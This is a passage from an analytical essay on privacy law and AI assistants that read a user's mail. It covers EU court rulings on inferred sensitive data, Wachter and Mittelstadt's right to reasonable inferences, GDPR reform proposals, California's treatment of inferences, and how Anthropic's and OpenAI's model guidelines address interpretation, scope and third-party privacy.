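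These rights are hard to use. Dana may not know that Ruth has an assistant. To get an answer, she might have to prove that she is the Dana in Ruth's mail by giving the company more data about herself. The company could also refuse to show her some of what it holds, since her request must not harm Ruth's rights, and the notes about Dana may reveal things about Ruth.

### Inferred and combined data in court

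The Court of Justice interprets the category of sensitive data broadly. In Case C-184/20 (2022), it held that publishing data from which people can deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. The case concerned the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organization who refused to file a declaration of interests. The law would have required an ethics commission to publish much of the declaration online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but anyone who sees it beside the declarant's name can usually deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court also found that publishing the partner's name wasn't strictly necessary to prevent conflicts of interest.

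Almost every inbox contains names like this, along with medical appointment reminders, prayer-group invitations and political party newsletters. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that if a company collects a mixed set of data all at once and can't separate the items, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the stricter rules. Read literally, this ruling would make it very difficult to let an assistant index a mailbox. A company could argue that it doesn't try to deduce anything from most of the messages. It is unsettled how far that argument works, but it is much weaker for an assistant built partly to draw inferences.

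The rules on sensitive data can apply even when a company's inference is uncertain and might be about the wrong person. In October 2024, in a case about online pharmacies, the Court held that a customer's order for medicines sold only by pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may have bought them for somebody else. The concert-receipt example involves the same uncertainty.

On the same day, the Court decided case C-446/21, between Meta and Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Schrems had received advertisements aimed at gay men, although his Facebook profile did not mention his sexual orientation. An analysis he commissioned showed that someone could infer it from his list of friends, much as Garcia later did for people outside a network. Schrems had also referred to his sexual orientation in a public panel discussion.

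The Court ruled that data minimisation forbids a social network from combining and analysing everything it has obtained about a person, on or off the platform, for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". It also ruled that even if the remark at the panel had made his sexual orientation public, it did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation from elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Dana's announcing her pregnancy at a party would not allow a company to search her earlier messages for signs of it.

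The ruling concerns advertising, which Schrems had not asked for. Users do ask assistants for help, so an assistant may be able to justify using more data for longer. But the same minimisation principle applies to both, and a store of everything in a user's accounts, kept indefinitely in case it is useful, has the two features the Court objected to.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that EU law protects the data a company starts with better than the conclusions it draws. They cited a 2014 residence-permit case in which the Court of Justice held that applicants could see the personal data in an official's legal analysis but not the analysis itself. In a later case, the court treated an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data, but the candidate couldn't use data protection law to have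 the answers corrected after the exam.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposed a new right covering *high-risk inferences*, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

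The proposal addresses both whether an assistant's inferences are reliable and whether the company is entitled to make them. Under the first requirement, a company could not defend an inference about Dana's pregnancy just by showing that its statistics were good, and under the third, Ruth's consent to everything would not excuse a poor inference.

Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. "Reasonable" is also vague. The estimate that Dana has a 29% chance of being pregnant could be statistically sound, but most women like her would not be pregnant, so it is unclear whether inferring that she is would count as reasonable. Mainz argues that people may infer anything from information they obtained legitimately. If this is correct, it removes the privacy case for the right, but not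 the case based on accuracy or reputation.

The right would also not cover many of the inferences an assistant makes. A guess about Dana that affects only the menu might not count as high-risk, because choosing a cheese is a minor decision. The same guess could become high-risk in March, when Ruth asks who should lead the project. A company that keeps inferences for any later task can't know in advance which ones it would have to justify.

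### Proposed changes and regulators' guidance

The GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two regulations to simplify EU digital law, one to amend the GDPR and other laws, and one to amend the EU AI Act (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*). The regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), so news that the "Digital Omnibus" has become law doesn't mean the GDPR has changed.

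The most disputed GDPR proposal would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal data for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. According to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in general but opposed this change. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the new definition was removed in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, a draft dated 20 February 2026 for discussion among the member states. As of May, the latest step recorded in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* was an advisory committee's opinion from March. Two parliamentary committees were jointly responsible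 for the proposal.

The disputed definition would matter less for an assistant that reads mail, because messages contain names and addresses, so the company could identify Dana under either version. Another Commission proposal would affect assistants more, by creating a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The exception might help a company whose assistant accidentally found a reference to Dana's scan, but not one whose assistant searched for it.

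Regulators have published little that is specific to agents. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report with what it called early thoughts and four scenarios for how agents might develop over the next two to five years. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO expressly did not intend the report as guidance. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing duties under the UK's version of the GDPR still apply, and that the ICO did not prescribe detailed safeguards. Developers still have to work out from general principles, for example, how many months of mail an assistant may search.

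### California's treatment of inferences

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, deals with inferences more directly by counting them as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. An entry such as "likes heavy metal" fits that description. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that a person who asks a business what it knows about them is entitled to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. The business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm it used to draw them.

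Europeans would have to argue from general principles and court rulings to reach a similar result, but the GDPR restricts companies earlier, because they need a legal basis before they process personal data. California's law requires processing to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, but it doesn't require a legal basis in advance, and most of its protections depend on people using their rights afterwards. Its right to delete covers information that a business collected *from* the person, so it might not cover conclusions that the business drew itself. California's law also applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or have data on large numbers of people.

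Its definition of sensitive information includes the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. Dana wrote to Ruth, not to the company, so her message qualifies even if it is only about parking. People can tell a business to limit its use of such information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. An assistant that only finds the time of the dinner would therefore face less legal risk than one that works out why Dana has stopped drinking.

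### What developers tell their models

The two leading published rulebooks for AI models start from much the same problem as section 2.02, which is how to interpret an instruction that leaves things out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for OpenAI's models, but as instructions, each with a level of authority. OpenAI has revised the October 2025 text twice. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes to the rules for teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, along with minor edits, but no changes to the rules on interpretation, scope or privacy.

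#### Too literally or too liberally

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the user's deeper aims and the standards they would take for granted. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point out the second bug but need not fix it.

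OpenAI similarly tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to draw on context, background knowledge and the user's history when available. It limits action more firmly, saying that a model should never pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say to the colleague but must not message them itself.

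#### What users "really" want

Anthropic tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, "beyond what is reasonable", and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term wellbeing but also respect their right to make decisions about their own life. If a man whose doctor has told him to eat fish asks Claude to book a steakhouse, he could therefore expect Claude to book it, perhaps after mentioning the doctor's advice.

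OpenAI tells its models to assume, when they know little, that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid asking trivial questions. Like the guess "wants the drug" in the stroke study, this assumption relies on a base rate, so it will usually be right but will fail users who want something unusual. The Restatement, by contrast, uses its reasonable person to interpret the principal's words rather than to infer the principal's tastes.

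For models that can act, OpenAI adds that the model and the user should share an understanding of which steps the model may take, what it may spend and what data it may use. This scope should include only the access the task needs. If wider access would substantially improve the result, the model has to ask for it, and it may not exceed the scope even when that seems best for the user. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a trip to London booked through a saved travel account. The model first states its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right.

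This is closer to a rule about how far to look than anything in the constitution's guidance on helpfulness. But OpenAI also lets a product's design set the scope. If Ruth once turned on access to her mail, a developer could treat her whole inbox as within the agreed scope for every later task, and the rule would then do little to protect Dana's messages.

OpenAI's limits on a model's goals also resemble the duty of loyalty. A model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* contains a related commitment about the company's intentions in training.

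#### Other people's privacy

OpenAI prohibits its models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and neither users nor developers can override this rule. A model may give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. A separate rule allows models to transform material that the user supplies. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, the model should assume that the user has the right to share the file and make the table.

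These rules don't directly cover Dana's message. Ruth gave the assistant access to the mailbox containing it but didn't upload it, and she hasn't asked for private information about anyone. If she asked whether Dana was pregnant, the privacy rule would probably apply. But if the assistant works it out unprompted while planning a menu, it has to rely on more general instructions, such as the one to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user.

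Anthropic's constitution relies on Claude's judgment. Claude acts for its principals but should still consider other people's interests. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the many values Claude should weigh when its help might cause harm, but gives them no fixed rank. Its firmest protection against unauthorized data collection is that Claude should not help a business exploit users in this way. That protection doesn't extend to a user's friends.

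Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains that rules are more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. In Dana's case, OpenAI's rule gives a clear answer about the mayor's phone number and almost none about an inference from a friend's email. Anthropic's approach covers the inference, but nobody outside the company can say in advance how much weight Claude will give Dana. The constitution and section 2.02 both depend on the word "reasonable". Courts have had many disputes like the one about the shingles to work out what it means in section 2.02, but no court rules on how Claude reads a request. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.
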